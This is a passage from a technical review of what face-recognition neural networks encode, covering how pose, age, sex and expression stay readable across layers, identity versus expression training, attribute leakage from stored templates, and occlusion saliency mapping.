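| 9th residual block | 2,057 (a sample) | 1.48 | 8.64° |
| Last pooling layer | 2,048 | 1.23 | 11.57° |
| Final fully connected layer | 512 | 0.59 | 11.65° |

The two measures rank the layers in the same order, consistent with Dhar and colleagues' remark that they agree, but they differ in how much loss they show between the last two layers. Yaw expressivity halves, whereas the linear error grows by less than a tenth of a degree. Part of the reason may be that the regression on the pooling layer fits 2,048 weights to only 3,000 training photographs and so overfits badly, which would inflate its error. A linear readout of the final layer still estimates the angle of the head to within about 12 degrees.

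The ranking of age, sex and yaw is less informative than it looks. Dhar and colleagues give three reasons why age may score high. Most people in IJB-C were photographed over a short period, so age partly identifies them. The age labels are estimates based on appearance. Age also varies more than the other attributes, which leaves more uncertainty for the features to reduce.

The last of these matters a lot because the expressivity of a two-valued attribute can't exceed 0.69, while that of ten equally common age bands could reach log 10, or about 2.3. The limit of 0.69 isn't strict here, since the sex label was a probability. Age could therefore outrank sex even if a readout got every person's sex right and often missed their age. The paper also interprets the ranking as the order of importance for recognition, but expressivity only measures how much information about an attribute is present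 in the features, not whether the network uses it.

### How readable information can rise with depth

The rise in yaw expressivity from 1.36 to 1.48 seems to contradict the data processing inequality, which states that a layer computed from an earlier one can't contain more information about anything than the earlier one did. Identity expressivity is lowest near the input, even though the photograph must contain at least as much information about identity as any layer.

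This happens because expressivity, like the usable information defined earlier, depends on what a particular readout can extract. Suppose a layer has two units that each respond at +1 or −1, and a face is frontal exactly when the two responses have the same sign. No weighted sum of the two responses separates frontal faces from the rest. If a unit in the next layer multiplies them, a linear readout can identify frontal faces. The next layer adds no information about pose, but represents it in a simpler form that a linear readout can use. Dhar and colleagues likewise distinguish a representation from its information content.

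Sampling could also explain the rise in the yaw figures. Convolutional layers are very large, so the researchers used a random sample of channels: 11 of 1,024 in the 7th block and 42 of 2,048 in the 9th. The 42 later channels depend on all of the earlier ones, including the 1,013 that weren't sampled, so the theorem doesn't apply to these samples. A different draw of channels might not have shown the rise.

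### What happens over training

Dhar and colleagues also followed the final layer during training, which started from networks that had learned to recognise objects. They report that the expressivities of yaw, sex and age peaked within the first 25,000 iterations for the ResNet-101 and 40,000 for the other network. Yaw then fell quickly, and age and sex fell slightly. The paper's own figures for the ResNet-101 support this for yaw but not for age:

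| Iterations | Yaw expressivity | Yaw error | Age expressivity | Age error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 1.13 | 9.40° | – | – |
| 50,000 | – | – | 1.22 | 8.06 years |
| 100,000 | 0.68 | 11.27° | 1.39 | 7.70 years |
| 200,000 | 0.59 | 11.65° | 1.19 | 8.11 years |

Age expressivity rises between 50,000 and 100,000 iterations. If it also peaked early, it must have exceeded 1.39 before iteration 25,000, dropped to 1.22 and then climbed again. The linear readout also performs best at 100,000 iterations, so the rise is probably not just noise in the expressivity estimate. Expressivity falls by a net 0.03 between 50,000 and 200,000 iterations, which is hard to call a trend with one training run per architecture.

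The evidence is much clearer for yaw. Its expressivity nearly halves while identity expressivity generally rises, as we'd expect if training on identity suppresses pose.

### Which layer suits which attribute

If training on identity suppresses whatever varies between photographs of one person, those attributes should be easier to read from layers below the top one. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, compared three layers of a network trained to tell apart 8,000 celebrities. Attributes tied to identity, such as sex and race, were easiest to read from the top layer. The top layer was weaker than the two below it for attributes that can change between photographs, such as expressions, hats and sunglasses. The comparison covers only selected attributes and one small network.

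In *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, Diniz and Schwartz (2021) trained a ResNet-50 on identity six times from different random starts and tested every convolutional layer on the 40 attributes in CelebA, a set of labelled celebrity photographs. For most attributes, accuracy levelled off early or rose gently after the first few layers. It fell with depth for a few, including blur, pale skin (which partly reflects the lighting) and the position of the mouth.

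Glasses and hats don't fit the pattern, because they remained highly readable from the network's features even though people can take them off. Diniz and Schwartz suggest that many people in the training data habitually wear the same accessories, which makes glasses a useful clue to who someone is. If so, which attributes an identity network keeps as though they were permanent depends on its training photographs. The researchers also suggest that in the early layers, with up to 800,000 numbers per photograph, almost any set of features might be enough to predict a simple attribute. An untrained network would have been a good control for that possibility.

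#### Retraining the top of the network

Baumgartner and Culpepper (2016, *Deep Architectures for Face Attributes*) retrained an identity network for each attribute instead of reading a frozen layer. They removed the top of the network and started retraining from six different depths. If more layers must be retrained for an attribute, the identity network has presumably suppressed it earlier. Retraining only the last layer worked best for sex (99% correct) and ethnicity (72%). Accuracy for age, in 14 bands, rose from 24% with only the last layer retrained to 40% when retraining started a few layers lower. Emotion needed the most retraining.

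The paper's explanation is that identity doesn't change with age or emotion, so the upper layers should become insensitive to both. That seems generally right, but the results don't reliably show at which layers this happens. Age accuracy was 40% from one starting layer and 6%, about chance, from the next one up. A gradual loss of information wouldn't produce such a sharp drop followed by a recovery to 24%, so the 6% run may have failed. The number of labels also ranged from 197,000 for ethnicity to 6 million for sex, and retraining many layers with few labels leads to overfitting.

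#### Reusing identity filters

In *Low-Cost Transfer Learning of Face Tasks*, John, Dua and colleagues (2019) tested how well a linear regression could predict facial attributes from the responses of VGG-Face, a network trained for face recognition on 2.6 million images. They averaged each filter's responses over the image and fitted the regression to those averages. For comparison, they fine-tuned the whole network for each attribute.

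| Attribute | Regression on the identity network | Network fine-tuned for the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| Facial hair | 94.3% | 96.1% |
| Accessories | 92.7% | 94.8% |
| Head pose, 9 classes | 85.2% | 96.6% |
| Age, 10 bands | 42.5% | 61.7% |

By this measure, sex is almost fully available in the identity network, while pose and age are much less so. Dhar and colleagues found a different order, with age first. Both results can be right, because they measured expressivity, which is how much uncertainty about an attribute the features remove, whereas this comparison measures how close the readout comes to a specialised network.

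The 85.2% pose result probably overstates how much the identity network keeps about pose. The pose classes were 60 degrees wide, so most celebrity portraits probably fall into the middle one, and always guessing that class might do well. John and colleagues also ran the regression on the five networks they had fine-tuned for tasks other than pose, and all five gave better pose readouts than the identity network (86.9% to 89.4%). All of these networks started from VGG-Face, so further training on a task like sex or accessories seems to have made pose slightly more readable. The age and pose labels came from other models, so those readouts partly measure agreement with the models' mistakes.

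Of the convolutional layers in VGG-Face, John and colleagues found that pose and age could both be decoded best from the last. Pose may still fade towards the top of the network, because they did not test the fully connected layers above that one. In the ResNet-101, most of the drop in yaw expressivity came after the convolutional layers.

### Single units and whole layers

These readouts combine many units, so they don't show whether an identity network has a single unit that encodes sex. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) looked for one among the 512 top-layer units of a ResNet-101, using about 22,000 IJB-C photographs. They tested random subsets of units, then each unit on its own.

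Recognition still worked with almost all the units removed. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a matching pair of photographs gets a higher similarity than a non-matching pair. It was close to 1 with all 512 units, 0.95 with 16 and 0.72 with two. Removing units harmed predictions of sex and viewpoint more. With all the units, a linear classifier got 91.1% of sex labels right, and a linear regression estimated yaw to within 7.35 degrees. Sex accuracy declined steadily as units were removed, and with 32 units the yaw estimate was no better than chance.

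Individual units carry a lot of information about identity and very little about sex or viewpoint. On average, identity explained 69.1% of the variance in a unit's response, compared with 0.45% for sex and 0.2% for viewpoint. The identity figure is somewhat inflated, though it would still be much larger than the other two after correction. Sorting 22,000 photographs into 3,531 people would explain about 16% of the variance even if the responses were random. The figure also includes whatever sex explains, because each person has one sex label.

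Parde and colleagues found that 71.5% of the units responded significantly differently to men and women. That could be an overestimate, because the test treats several photographs of one person as independent evidence.

The whole layer was much easier to interpret. The researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds new axes for the layer's responses and orders them by how much the responses vary along each. Identity information lay mostly along the first 150 axes, sex between about the 150th and 200th, and viewpoint beyond the 200th. Every unit overlapped about equally with all of these axes, so each one mixed the three kinds of information, as in the rotated network from the toy example.

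This also explains how the embeddings can retain pose even though training works against it. Pose is encoded in directions along which the embeddings vary little, so it hardly changes the distances between faces, but a regression can still recover it by giving those directions large weights. The low variance also means that a comparison by CKA would barely reflect pose.

Diniz and Schwartz seem to report the opposite. They also looked for the best filter (one channel) and the best neuron (one position within a channel) for each attribute:

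| Attribute | Best layer | Best filter | Best neuron | Network fine-tuned for attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.7% | 96.4% | 96.2% | 98.2% |
| Eyeglasses | 98.3% | 96.7% | 96.1% | 99.5% |
| Hat | 97.5% | 95.1% | 96.3% | 98.9% |
| Brown hair | 74.0% | 67.3% | 64.2% | 86.2% |
| Average of 40 | 83.1% | 79.5% | 77.4% | 90.2% |

In the top layer of the network that Parde and colleagues studied, by contrast, sex explained at most 4.1% of the variance in any unit's responses. If responses to each sex follow a bell curve with the same spread, a unit at that maximum would classify the sex of about 58% of faces correctly, compared with 96.2% for the best neuron here.

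Differences between layers explain most of the contradiction. Diniz and Schwartz searched every convolutional layer and kept the best neuron, so their table shows how good a single neuron can be, not how good a typical one is. When they used only the eight best neurons in each layer, accuracy nearly matched that of the whole layer in the middle of the network but fell far below it in the last layers. They suggest that neurons in the last layers begin to specialise in identity, which spreads each attribute across many of them. An identity network may well, therefore, have a single neuron that indicates sex in its middle layers but none in its last layers.

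Liu and colleagues reported top-layer units for sex and race in their network. As evidence, they sorted photographs by a unit's response and averaged the faces with high, medium and low responses. Averaging removes differences that aren't consistent between the groups, so even a unit that responds only slightly more to one sex can produce a convincingly male or female average face. The averages don't show how accurately such a unit would classify individual people.

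### Attributes in stored face templates

Recognition systems store each enrolled person's final embedding, which is then called a template, and usually discard the outputs of intermediate layers. If attributes such as age and sex can be read from templates, anyone who steals a database of them may learn more than the enrolled people agreed to reveal.

Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Identity*, tested templates from FaceNet and from ArcFace, another widely used recognition model. They trained a neural network to predict 113 attributes from the templates and tested it on people who were not in the training data. Of these attributes, 40 come from the CelebA dataset and 73 from LFW, so an attribute in both, such as sex, counts twice. They called an attribute "easily predictable" if balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was above 90%, and "predictable"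 if it passed 90% only on the half of the predictions in which the classifier was most confident. They found that 39 attributes were easily predictable, 35 were predictable and 39 met neither standard.

Hairstyle, hair colour, beards and accessories were mostly easy to predict, whereas the shape of the nose, mouth and face was harder. This surprised Terhörst and colleagues, who expected a recognition system to rely on the shape of the face and ignore the hair. But some of these labels are hard to predict from any features. In Diniz and Schwartz's table, even networks fine-tuned for attributes reached only 76.6% for "pointy nose" and 73.7% for "oval face". A network can use the nose for recognition without sorting noses the way the labellers did. Correlations between attributes also make some of them easier to predict. In CelebA, lipstick and heavy makeup go with female faces, so a readout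 that detects sex also predicts makeup fairly well.

The same templates gave very different results on the two datasets:

| Attribute | FaceNet, CelebA | ArcFace, CelebA | FaceNet, LFW | ArcFace, LFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 98.9% | 98.4% | 98.3% | 83.9% |
| Eyeglasses | 97.3% | 90.6% | 96.1% | 90.0% |
| Blond hair | 91.9% | 90.1% | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Heavy makeup | 90.1% | 88.7% | 96.7% | 69.9% |

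A readout of sex from ArcFace reaches 98.4% on CelebA, though the LFW results alone would suggest that the network had discarded much of this information. The readout had far less to learn from on LFW, which has about 13,000 images to CelebA's 200,000, and the researchers had removed half of LFW's labels as unreliable. The LFW results illustrate their warning that a failed readout doesn't prove that an attribute is absent.

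The more recent *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) confirms that templates still contain these attributes. It turns templates from ArcFace and a newer model, AdaFace, back into pictures, and checks whether the pictures match the originals on seven attributes, including sex, age band and glasses. The pictures' similarity to the original faces, as measured by the recognition models, was below 0.16, compared with about 0.5 for two real photographs of one person and 0.08 for strangers. A generator specialised in faces reached 0.24 to 0.28. Because a generator has to fill in whatever it can't recover from the template, beards in the decoded pictures are evidence about the templates only if they match beards in the original faces more often than chance.

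Öztürk and colleagues tried to remove sex from ArcFace embeddings without retraining the network. They trained a linear map to compress each embedding so that a classifier couldn't tell the person's sex but photographs of the same person stayed similar. They then trained four kinds of classifier to recover sex from the compressed embeddings. When the best of these reached only 52.5% accuracy, with chance at 50%, the system still accepted 82.4% of genuine matches, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method.

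This doesn't contradict their proof, which concerns templates that identify people perfectly. The protection also fails for anyone whose template the attacker has already labelled, because the attacker can match the two templates and copy the label. The choice of readout matters here too. Öztürk and colleagues found that the classifier used to train a removal method can fall to chance accuracy while a new classifier, trained afterwards on the same templates, still predicts the attribute.

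## Do identity networks and expression networks learn each other's task?

Identity networks keep a good deal of information about attributes that aren't in their training labels. To find out whether this is peculiar to training on identity, we also need to test whether a network trained on an attribute can recognise people. Expression is a useful attribute for this test because it carries very little information about who someone is.

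The classical view in neuroscience is that the brain recognises identity and expression in separate pathways, each of which discards information the other needs. In *Challenging the Classical View*, Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues (2023) tested whether artificial networks trained on one of these tasks discard the information needed for the other. Each network's features supported the other task well above chance. But the expression networks were worse at identity than networks trained on aerial photographs of land, so it's doubtful that learning expressions taught them much about identity.

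### One architecture, two tasks

All the networks were small DenseNets with one convolutional layer, three dense blocks and a linear classifier. Each layer in a dense block receives the outputs of all the earlier layers in that block. The identity networks learned to identify 1,503 celebrities from 28,709 CelebA photographs. The expression networks learned to classify seven expressions from the same number of photographs in FER2013, a standard expression dataset. All the images were greyscale and 48 pixels wide, to match FER2013.

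The controls were scene networks, which learned to sort the aerial photographs into 21 types of land use, and untrained networks, which had random weights. Schwartz and colleagues ran ten networks of each kind from different seeds and averaged the results.

On new photographs from their own datasets, the identity networks got 26.5% of names right, where chance accuracy is below 0.1%. The expression networks got 63.5% of expressions right, close to the 65% that people score on FER2013.

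The researchers then froze the networks and trained linear readouts on KDEF, a set of posed photographs of 70 people showing seven expressions each. They used three views: frontal, 45 degrees to the left and 45 degrees to the right. Each readout learned from two of the views and had to label faces in the third. This is a hard test, because turning the head changes every part of the image. The readouts from the last dense block gave these results:

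| Network | Identity (chance 1.4%) | Expression (chance 14%) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 53.82% | 44.37% |
| Expression | 20.20% | 53.43% |
| Scene | 29.6% | 33.0% |
| Untrained | 6.10% | 16.51% |
| Raw pixels, no network | 6.31% | 20.40% |

The identity network scores 33.6 points higher than the expression network on identity, and the expression network scores 9.1 points higher than the identity network on expression. These gaps aren't quite comparable because chance accuracy is much higher for expression. Counting only accuracy above chance, the identity network reaches 77% of the expression network's score on expression, while the expression network reaches 36% of the identity network's score on identity. By either measure, identity training transfers to expression better than expression training transfers to identity.

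Differences of a few points are weak evidence here, even with ten seeds. *Spontaneous Learning of Face Identity in Expression-Trained Deep Nets*, a shorter conference version by Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues, reports 48.35% and 42.1% for the identity network, with almost identical figures for the others.

### Why does a scene network recognise people?

The scene network scores 9.4 points higher than the expression network at identity, although it was trained on land use, with only 1,890 photographs and no faces. So we can't attribute the expression network's 20.2% to learning expressions in particular. Expression training may even suppress identity to some extent, as the classical view would predict, but the FER2013 photographs could also just be worse for learning general visual features.

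The evidence that the tasks help each other seems stronger in the other direction. The identity network beats the scene network at expression recognition by 11.4 points, so either the identity labels or the experience with faces helped.

Schwartz and colleagues leave open why the scene network does so well. One likely reason is that general visual features also work well for faces. In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024), networks trained on objects learned to recognise 1,000 people when only their final layer was retrained. They also showed some human-like effects, such as particular difficulty with upside-down faces, even when the original training included no animals.

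### An easier test

In her dissertation, *Reevaluating the Ventral and Lateral Temporal Neural Pathways in Face Processing*, Schwartz (2024) tested the same DenseNets without an unseen view. She trained the identity readout on six expressions and tested whether it could identify people showing the seventh. She trained the expression readout on 63 people and tested whether it could label the expressions of the other seven. She also trained two ResNet-18 networks on the same datasets and added a third trained to recognise objects from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs.

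| Network | Identity | Expression |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, identity | 95.2% | 77.7% |
| DenseNet, expression | 89.7% | 81.9% |
| ResNet-18, identity | 91.5% | 55.7% |
| ResNet-18, expression | 80.1% | 66.4% |
| ResNet-18, objects | 96.2% | 61.4% |

The expression DenseNet's identity accuracy is 89.7% when the readout has been trained on the same view of each person, but 20.2% on an unseen view, so its features do little to connect different views of one person. (Some of the 89.7% may come from simple cues like hair and lighting, which don't change when someone smiles.) Most of the identity DenseNet's 33.6-point advantage therefore seems to be tolerance to viewpoint. This makes sense because CelebA shows people in varying poses, and the identity network is trained to give every image of a person the same label. FER2013 has no identity labels, so the expression network isn't trained to treat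 two views as the same person.

The results also replicate the main pattern with a second architecture, though they come from the same laboratory. In all four comparisons between the two face-trained networks, the network trained on the tested task scores higher, by 4 to 11 points. However, the object network scores higher than the identity ResNet-18 on both tasks, so a large and varied set of training photographs can matter more than whether the training task involves faces.

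The 2023 paper lists 2,520 to 2,646 KDEF images for training the readouts and 294 to 420 for testing them. Those numbers fit the easier test exactly, whereas holding out one view in three would give 1,960 training images and 980 test images. The published accuracies are so far below those on the easier test that they probably come from the unseen view, and the listed sizes are probably a mistake.

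### Do the two tasks use the same features?

Learning to recognize either identity or expression might help with the other because both depend on the same features. Schwartz and colleagues checked for shared features with a congruence coefficient, which measures how much the directions that separate people in a layer overlap with the directions that separate expressions.

They first averaged a layer's responses to each person over all that person's expressions, which gives 70 patterns, and used principal component analysis to find the five directions along which these patterns vary most. They then did the same for the seven expressions, averaging over people. The congruence is

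$$C = \sum_{j=1}^{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \cos^2\theta_{jk}$$

where $\theta_{jk}$ is the angle between the $j$-th identity direction and the $k$-th expression direction. It is 5 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if every identity direction is at right angles to every expression direction. In the second case, a change of expression moves a face's representation without changing its position along any of the five identity directions.

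Congruence fell from layer to layer in both the identity and the expression networks, meaning that identity and expression became more nearly orthogonal with depth. Shared features are therefore a poor explanation of why both became easier to read. This fits Parde and colleagues' finding that identity and viewpoint lay mostly along different axes in the top layer of a much larger identity network.

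But congruence also fell with depth in the scene network, which had learned neither task. It stayed higher there than in the face networks, so face training seems to increase the separation without being necessary for it. Comparisons between layers are also less reliable than comparisons between networks, because congruence can fall just because a layer is wider. Two random sets of five directions have an average congruence of $25/d$ in a layer with $d$ features. An untrained network would have shown how much of the fall is due to width, but Schwartz and colleagues computed congruence only for trained networks.

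Five directions also capture expression more completely than identity. The averages for seven expressions can differ along at most six directions, so five capture nearly all the variation among them. The averages for 70 people can differ along as many as 69 directions, and the coefficient doesn't measure any overlap with expression in the other 64.

### Shared information or distinct emphasis?

There are two ways to read these results. Schwartz and colleagues emphasise shared information, arguing that recognising identity and recognising expression are complementary tasks because identity and expression affect the same pixels. For example, knowing whether someone is smiling helps to determine whether they have a wide mouth. A network that learns to separate the two influences for one task would then have learned part of what it needs for the other.

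The other interpretation is that networks emphasize different properties depending on their task. When the researchers plotted the deeper layers' responses along the two main directions for each property, faces clustered visibly by the property the network was trained to recognize but not by the other one. Schwartz also found this difference when she compared whole layers. She measured how differently each network represented pairs of KDEF photographs, and the correlation between the identity and expression networks' measurements fell steadily with depth.

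These readings can both be true, because identity and expression may be recoverable from each network even if the two networks arrange the faces differently in feature space.

The stronger claim, that learning one property promotes learning the other, has much weaker support. It is plausible that learning identity promotes learning expression, since the identity network beat the scene network on expression. The scene network's result counts against the reverse effect.

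The geometric comparison also lacks a baseline. Two identity networks with different seeds might also become less similar with depth, though probably by less. Schwartz compared both kinds of network with recordings from 24 face-selective electrodes in the brains of patients awaiting epilepsy surgery, and found only weak evidence that either kind matched the recordings better. Untrained networks matched them about as well. So two networks can differ clearly from each other and still resemble a third system about equally.

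### Why expression gets easier to read while pose fades

Schwartz and colleagues found that both properties were easiest to read from the last block, whichever task the network had learned:

| Layer | Identity network: identity | Identity network: expression | Expression network: identity | Expression network: expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 9.61% | 17.61% | 9.56% | 17.22% |
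| Block 1 | 11.91% | 16.67% | 6.32% | 17.31% |
| Block 2 | 22.65% | 23.02% | 14.81% | 24.93% |
| Block 3 | 53.82% | 44.37% | 20.20% | 53.43% |

This seems to contradict Dhar and colleagues' finding that information about yaw, which also varies between photographs of one person, fell sharply towards the top of a large identity network.

Most of the conflict probably arises because the studies examined different layers. In the larger network, most of the fall came in the fully connected layer that produces the embedding. The DenseNet has no such layer, because its last block feeds directly into the classifier. Its three blocks may therefore correspond to the part of the larger network where information about pose was still becoming easier to read. Liu and colleagues' results support this explanation, because the top layer of their identity network was worse for expressions than the two layers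 below it.

The two measures also respond differently to pose. Schwartz and colleagues tested whether their readouts could recognise an expression, such as a smile, from a head angle left out of training. Features that change with head angle make this harder, so expression could become easier to read as a network becomes less sensitive to pose. Falling pose information and rising expression accuracy could therefore have the same cause. If so, expression accuracy should rise less with depth when the readout is trained on all three views.

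Pooling may explain part of the rise, but not all of it. The readout averages responses over windows of 8 by 8 positions. The network's response maps shrink with depth, from 48 positions across to 12, so in the last block one window covers two thirds of the width of the image. This gives some tolerance to rotation without any training. But the untrained network has the same pooling, and its expression accuracy stayed at about 16% throughout.

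#### Scale and accuracy

The small identity network may have kept information about expression because it wasn't very good at identity. Its accuracy was only 26.5%, and a better network might discard more. Savchenko (2021) gives some evidence on this in *Facial expression and attributes recognition based on multi-task learning*. He took networks trained for identity on about 3 million photographs and trained only a new classification layer for the eight expressions in AffectNet, where chance is 12.5%. For comparison, he also fine-tuned the whole networks.

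| Network | Identity accuracy on LFW | Expression, frozen network | Expression, fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENet-50 | 96.6% | 40.9% | 58.7% |
| MobileNet-v1 | 92.6% | 40.6% | 60.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 94.6% | 49.2% | 61.3% |
| RexNet-150 | 96.6% | 48.9% | – |

Savchenko concludes that identity features aren't suitable for reliable expression recognition, which is fair if the aim is a good product. But the frozen identity networks still score more than three times chance. When chance is subtracted from both scores, their accuracy is 59% to 75% of the fine-tuned networks'. The equivalent figure for the small DenseNet, relative to its expression-trained counterpart, is 77%. The datasets and comparisons differ too much to rank these figures, but they don't suggest that large-scale identity training removes most information about expression.

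A network's accuracy on identity also has no clear relation to its accuracy on expression. SENet-50 and RexNet-150 are equally good at identity but differ by 8 points on expression. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) even found that stronger networks seemed to retain more non-identity information than weaker ones, though it studied networks that recognise people from their whole bodies.

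So identification accuracy is a weak explanation, and the choice of layer is a better one. Decoding both yaw and expression from every layer of one large identity network, including the embedding, would test this directly.

### What the comparison can't separate

The DenseNet experiment controlled more variables than the six-model dissection did. Both face tasks used the same architecture, number of photographs and training schedule, and the ten seeds make it unlikely that a 33-point gap is due to chance. But the photographs came from different datasets. CelebA and FER2013 differ in the people, poses and expressions they show, and any of these differences could affect a readout on KDEF.

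Schwartz checked whether one training set was closer to KDEF. She correlated the object network's responses to random pairs of images, one from KDEF and one from a training set. FER2013 was more similar to KDEF in four of the five layers she compared, and CelebA was more similar in the deepest. So the identity network's advantage probably doesn't come from a closer overall match to the test images. But we can't tell from an average over random pairs whether CelebA has a more useful range of poses, which matters most for an unseen view.

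The two tasks also differ in their number of classes, with 1,503 names and seven expressions. Images 48 pixels wide leave out fine detail, such as small wrinkles around the eyes, that larger networks can use.

### Training on both tasks at once

If the tasks are complementary, a network that learns both should do well on both. In *Emergence of Interpretable Functional Specialization in Neural Networks*, Tazi, Berger and Freiwald (2023) trained three VGG11 networks on KDEF: one for identity, one for expression and one for both. They then trained a classifier on each network's second-to-last layer. The joint network did at least as well on each task as the network trained only for that task. They found the same pattern with FER2013 for expression and VoxCeleb, a dataset of interview videos, for identity.

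This shows that the tasks can share a network without harming each other, but not that they help each other. Each specialised network learned from photographs of 35 people, while the joint network learned from both groups and so had twice as many photographs. The extra photographs could have made up for any conflict between the tasks.

Tazi and colleagues also report that the specialised networks did poorly on each other's task, which seems to contradict what Schwartz and colleagues found. The disagreement comes partly from the baselines. Tazi and colleagues compare each network with the specialist, and by that standard Schwartz and colleagues' expression network also does badly at identity. Schwartz and colleagues mostly compare with chance, raw pixels and earlier layers. The choice of layer may also matter, because VGG11 has fully connected layers between its last convolution and its output,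 and Dhar and colleagues saw yaw information drop at that stage.

Tazi and colleagues mapped the image regions that contributed most to the joint network's outputs. The expression map covered a narrow vertical strip from the eyes to the mouth, and the identity map covered a larger area that included the shape of the face. The two maps also fell on opposite sides of the face. This may be an accident of training, since faces are roughly symmetrical and there is no obvious reason for identity to depend on one side and expression on the other. The error bars can't rule this out because they come from resampling the test images rather than retraining the network with different random seeds.

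### From identity to expression

Because expression datasets are small, developers have long fine-tuned identity networks to recognize expression. In *FaceNet2ExpNet*, Ding, Zhou and Chellappa (2016) examined what this changes inside a network. They took a VGG-16 trained to recognize identity on 2.6 million photographs and fine-tuned it on two expression datasets, CK+ and Oulu-CASIA.

For each unit, they took the 100 photographs with the strongest responses and counted how many showed each expression. The unit's entropy is

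$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of those photographs that show expression $i$. If all 100 show the same expression, the entropy is 0. If they are spread evenly over eight expressions, it is log 8, or about 2.08. A low entropy means that the unit is selective for expression.

Ding and colleagues report the number of low-entropy units in four layers. The layers differ greatly in size, so the table converts their counts into shares, using VGG-16's standard dimensions:

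| Layer | Units | CK+, before | CK+, after | Oulu-CASIA, before | Oulu-CASIA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th pooling layer | 100,352 | 7.7% | 7.7% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 5th pooling layer | 25,088 | 8.0% | 10.1% | 2.4% | 6.0% |
| 1st fully connected | 4,096 | 8.3% | 24.3% | 1.2% | 24.4% |
| 2nd fully connected | 4,096 | 6.1% | 20.9% | 0.8% | 27.3% |

Fine-tuning hardly changed the share in the lowest of these layers but greatly increased it in the top two. The effect of the new task on single units therefore appears mainly near the output, as we would expect. The measure can miss units that respond to rare expressions. CK+ has only 54 photographs of contempt, so the top 100 photographs for even a perfect contempt unit would include some that show something else.

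Ding and colleagues worried that the fine-tuned network still contained too much information about identity, so they trained a smaller network in two stages. It first learned to reproduce the fine-tuned network's responses in the 5th pooling layer, then learned expressions from the labels. On eight expressions in CK+, it reached 96.8%, compared with 88.7% for the same small network trained from scratch and 89.9% for the fine-tuned VGG-16. On Oulu-CASIA, the figures were 87.7%, 76.9% and 83.3%, in the same order. Learning from the fine-tuned network's responses clearly helped, but that network had already learned expressions, so we can't attribute the whole gain to identity features.

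In a cleaner comparison, Savchenko trained three of his architectures to recognize expressions, starting each once from ImageNet weights and once from identity weights. The identity weights gave scores 2 to 4 points higher on AffectNet. This doesn't isolate the effect of the identity labels, because the identity networks had started from ImageNet weights and then trained on 3 million faces. Training on faces for some other task might have helped as much.

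### When identity becomes a shortcut

A network trained on facial movements can also learn a lot about identity. In *Representation Learning and Identity Adversarial Training for Facial Behavior Understanding*, Ning, Onal Ertugrul and Salah (2024) trained a network to detect facial movements (action units). A linear readout of the frozen network then correctly identified the person in 83% of test images, where chance among the dataset's 41 people is 2.4%.

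This is much higher than the 20.2% for the expression DenseNet, but the test was much easier. The training and test images came from the same videos, so a readout could have used the background or the lighting to identify people. The network had also started from weights trained to reconstruct 9 million faces, and those weights may already have carried information about identity.

Ning and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, which has about 140,000 frames of just 41 people. The network can learn which movements each person tends to make and use the person's identity as a clue to the movement. To prevent this, they added a second output that predicted the person's identity and trained the rest of the network to make that prediction fail. Identity accuracy fell to 27.9%. Action unit detection on people outside the training set improved slightly, from 66.6% to 67.1% on F1, a score that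 combines missed detections and false alarms. On two other datasets, the gains were 0.6 and 1.4 points.

The improvement suggests that the original network was using identity and that this hurt its performance on new people. The test isn't a clean one, because the extra training changed the whole network instead of removing only identity information from a trained one. Still, it gives a reason for identity to appear in an expression network that doesn't depend on the two tasks being complementary. When the training set has few people and many photographs of each, recognizing the person is an easy way to guess the label.

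## What changes when the images stay the same and the task changes?

Schwartz and colleagues compared small identity and expression networks trained on different datasets, CelebA and FER2013, so part of the gap between the networks may come from the images rather than the tasks. Three other studies trained several networks on the same images but changed what the networks had to output. All three found differences, so the task does seem to matter. But none reports training each network from several seeds, so small differences are weak evidence of a task effect.

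John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021), in *Canonical Saliency Maps*, fine-tuned one identity network for four other face tasks. Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, trained five networks with different objectives on computer-generated faces. *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* (Gupta and Dobs, 2025) compares five networks that learned to name or merely to detect faces and objects. They controlled the following:

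| Study | Training images | Architecture | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and colleagues | Same for four of the five models | Same | Same for four of the five |
| Daube and colleagues | Same for all five | Same encoder, different output stages | Not specified |
| Gupta and Dobs | Same for three of the five | Same except for the number of classes | Not specified |

### Which parts of the face does each output depend on?

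John and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-Face on CelebA to produce four separate models, for sex, age, head pose and expression. The four models share the same training photographs, architecture and starting weights, so they form six well-matched pairs. Teotia and colleagues' dissection had only one such pair, the age and sex models. John and colleagues' identity model is VGG-Face itself, which was trained on a different dataset, so it is less well matched to the other four.

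The researchers used occlusion to find out which parts of a face matter to each model. The difficulty with comparing the results is that a nose falls on different pixels in different photographs. They therefore moved the results onto a standard face:

1. Fit the same 3D mesh to the photograph and to a picture of a neutral, frontal face. Each point of the mesh then marks the same facial feature in both pictures.
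2. Black out a patch of 15 by 15 pixels around one mesh point in the photograph, and record how far the network's confidence in the correct class drops.
3. Add this drop to the matching patch on the frontal face, and repeat for the other mesh points.
4. Divide the total at each pixel by the number of drops added there.

The resulting map gives each pixel $x$ of the frontal face the value

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{|A_x|}\sum_{n \in A_x} \left[\,\phi(I,c) - \phi(I_n,c)\,\right]$$

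where $\phi(I,c)$ is the network's confidence that photograph $I$ belongs to its correct class $c$, $I_n$ is the photograph with the patch at mesh point $n$ blacked out, and $A_x$ is the set of mesh points whose patches cover $x$. The division matters because the mesh points are denser in some places than others. Without it, the nose hardly showed up, since few points lie there.

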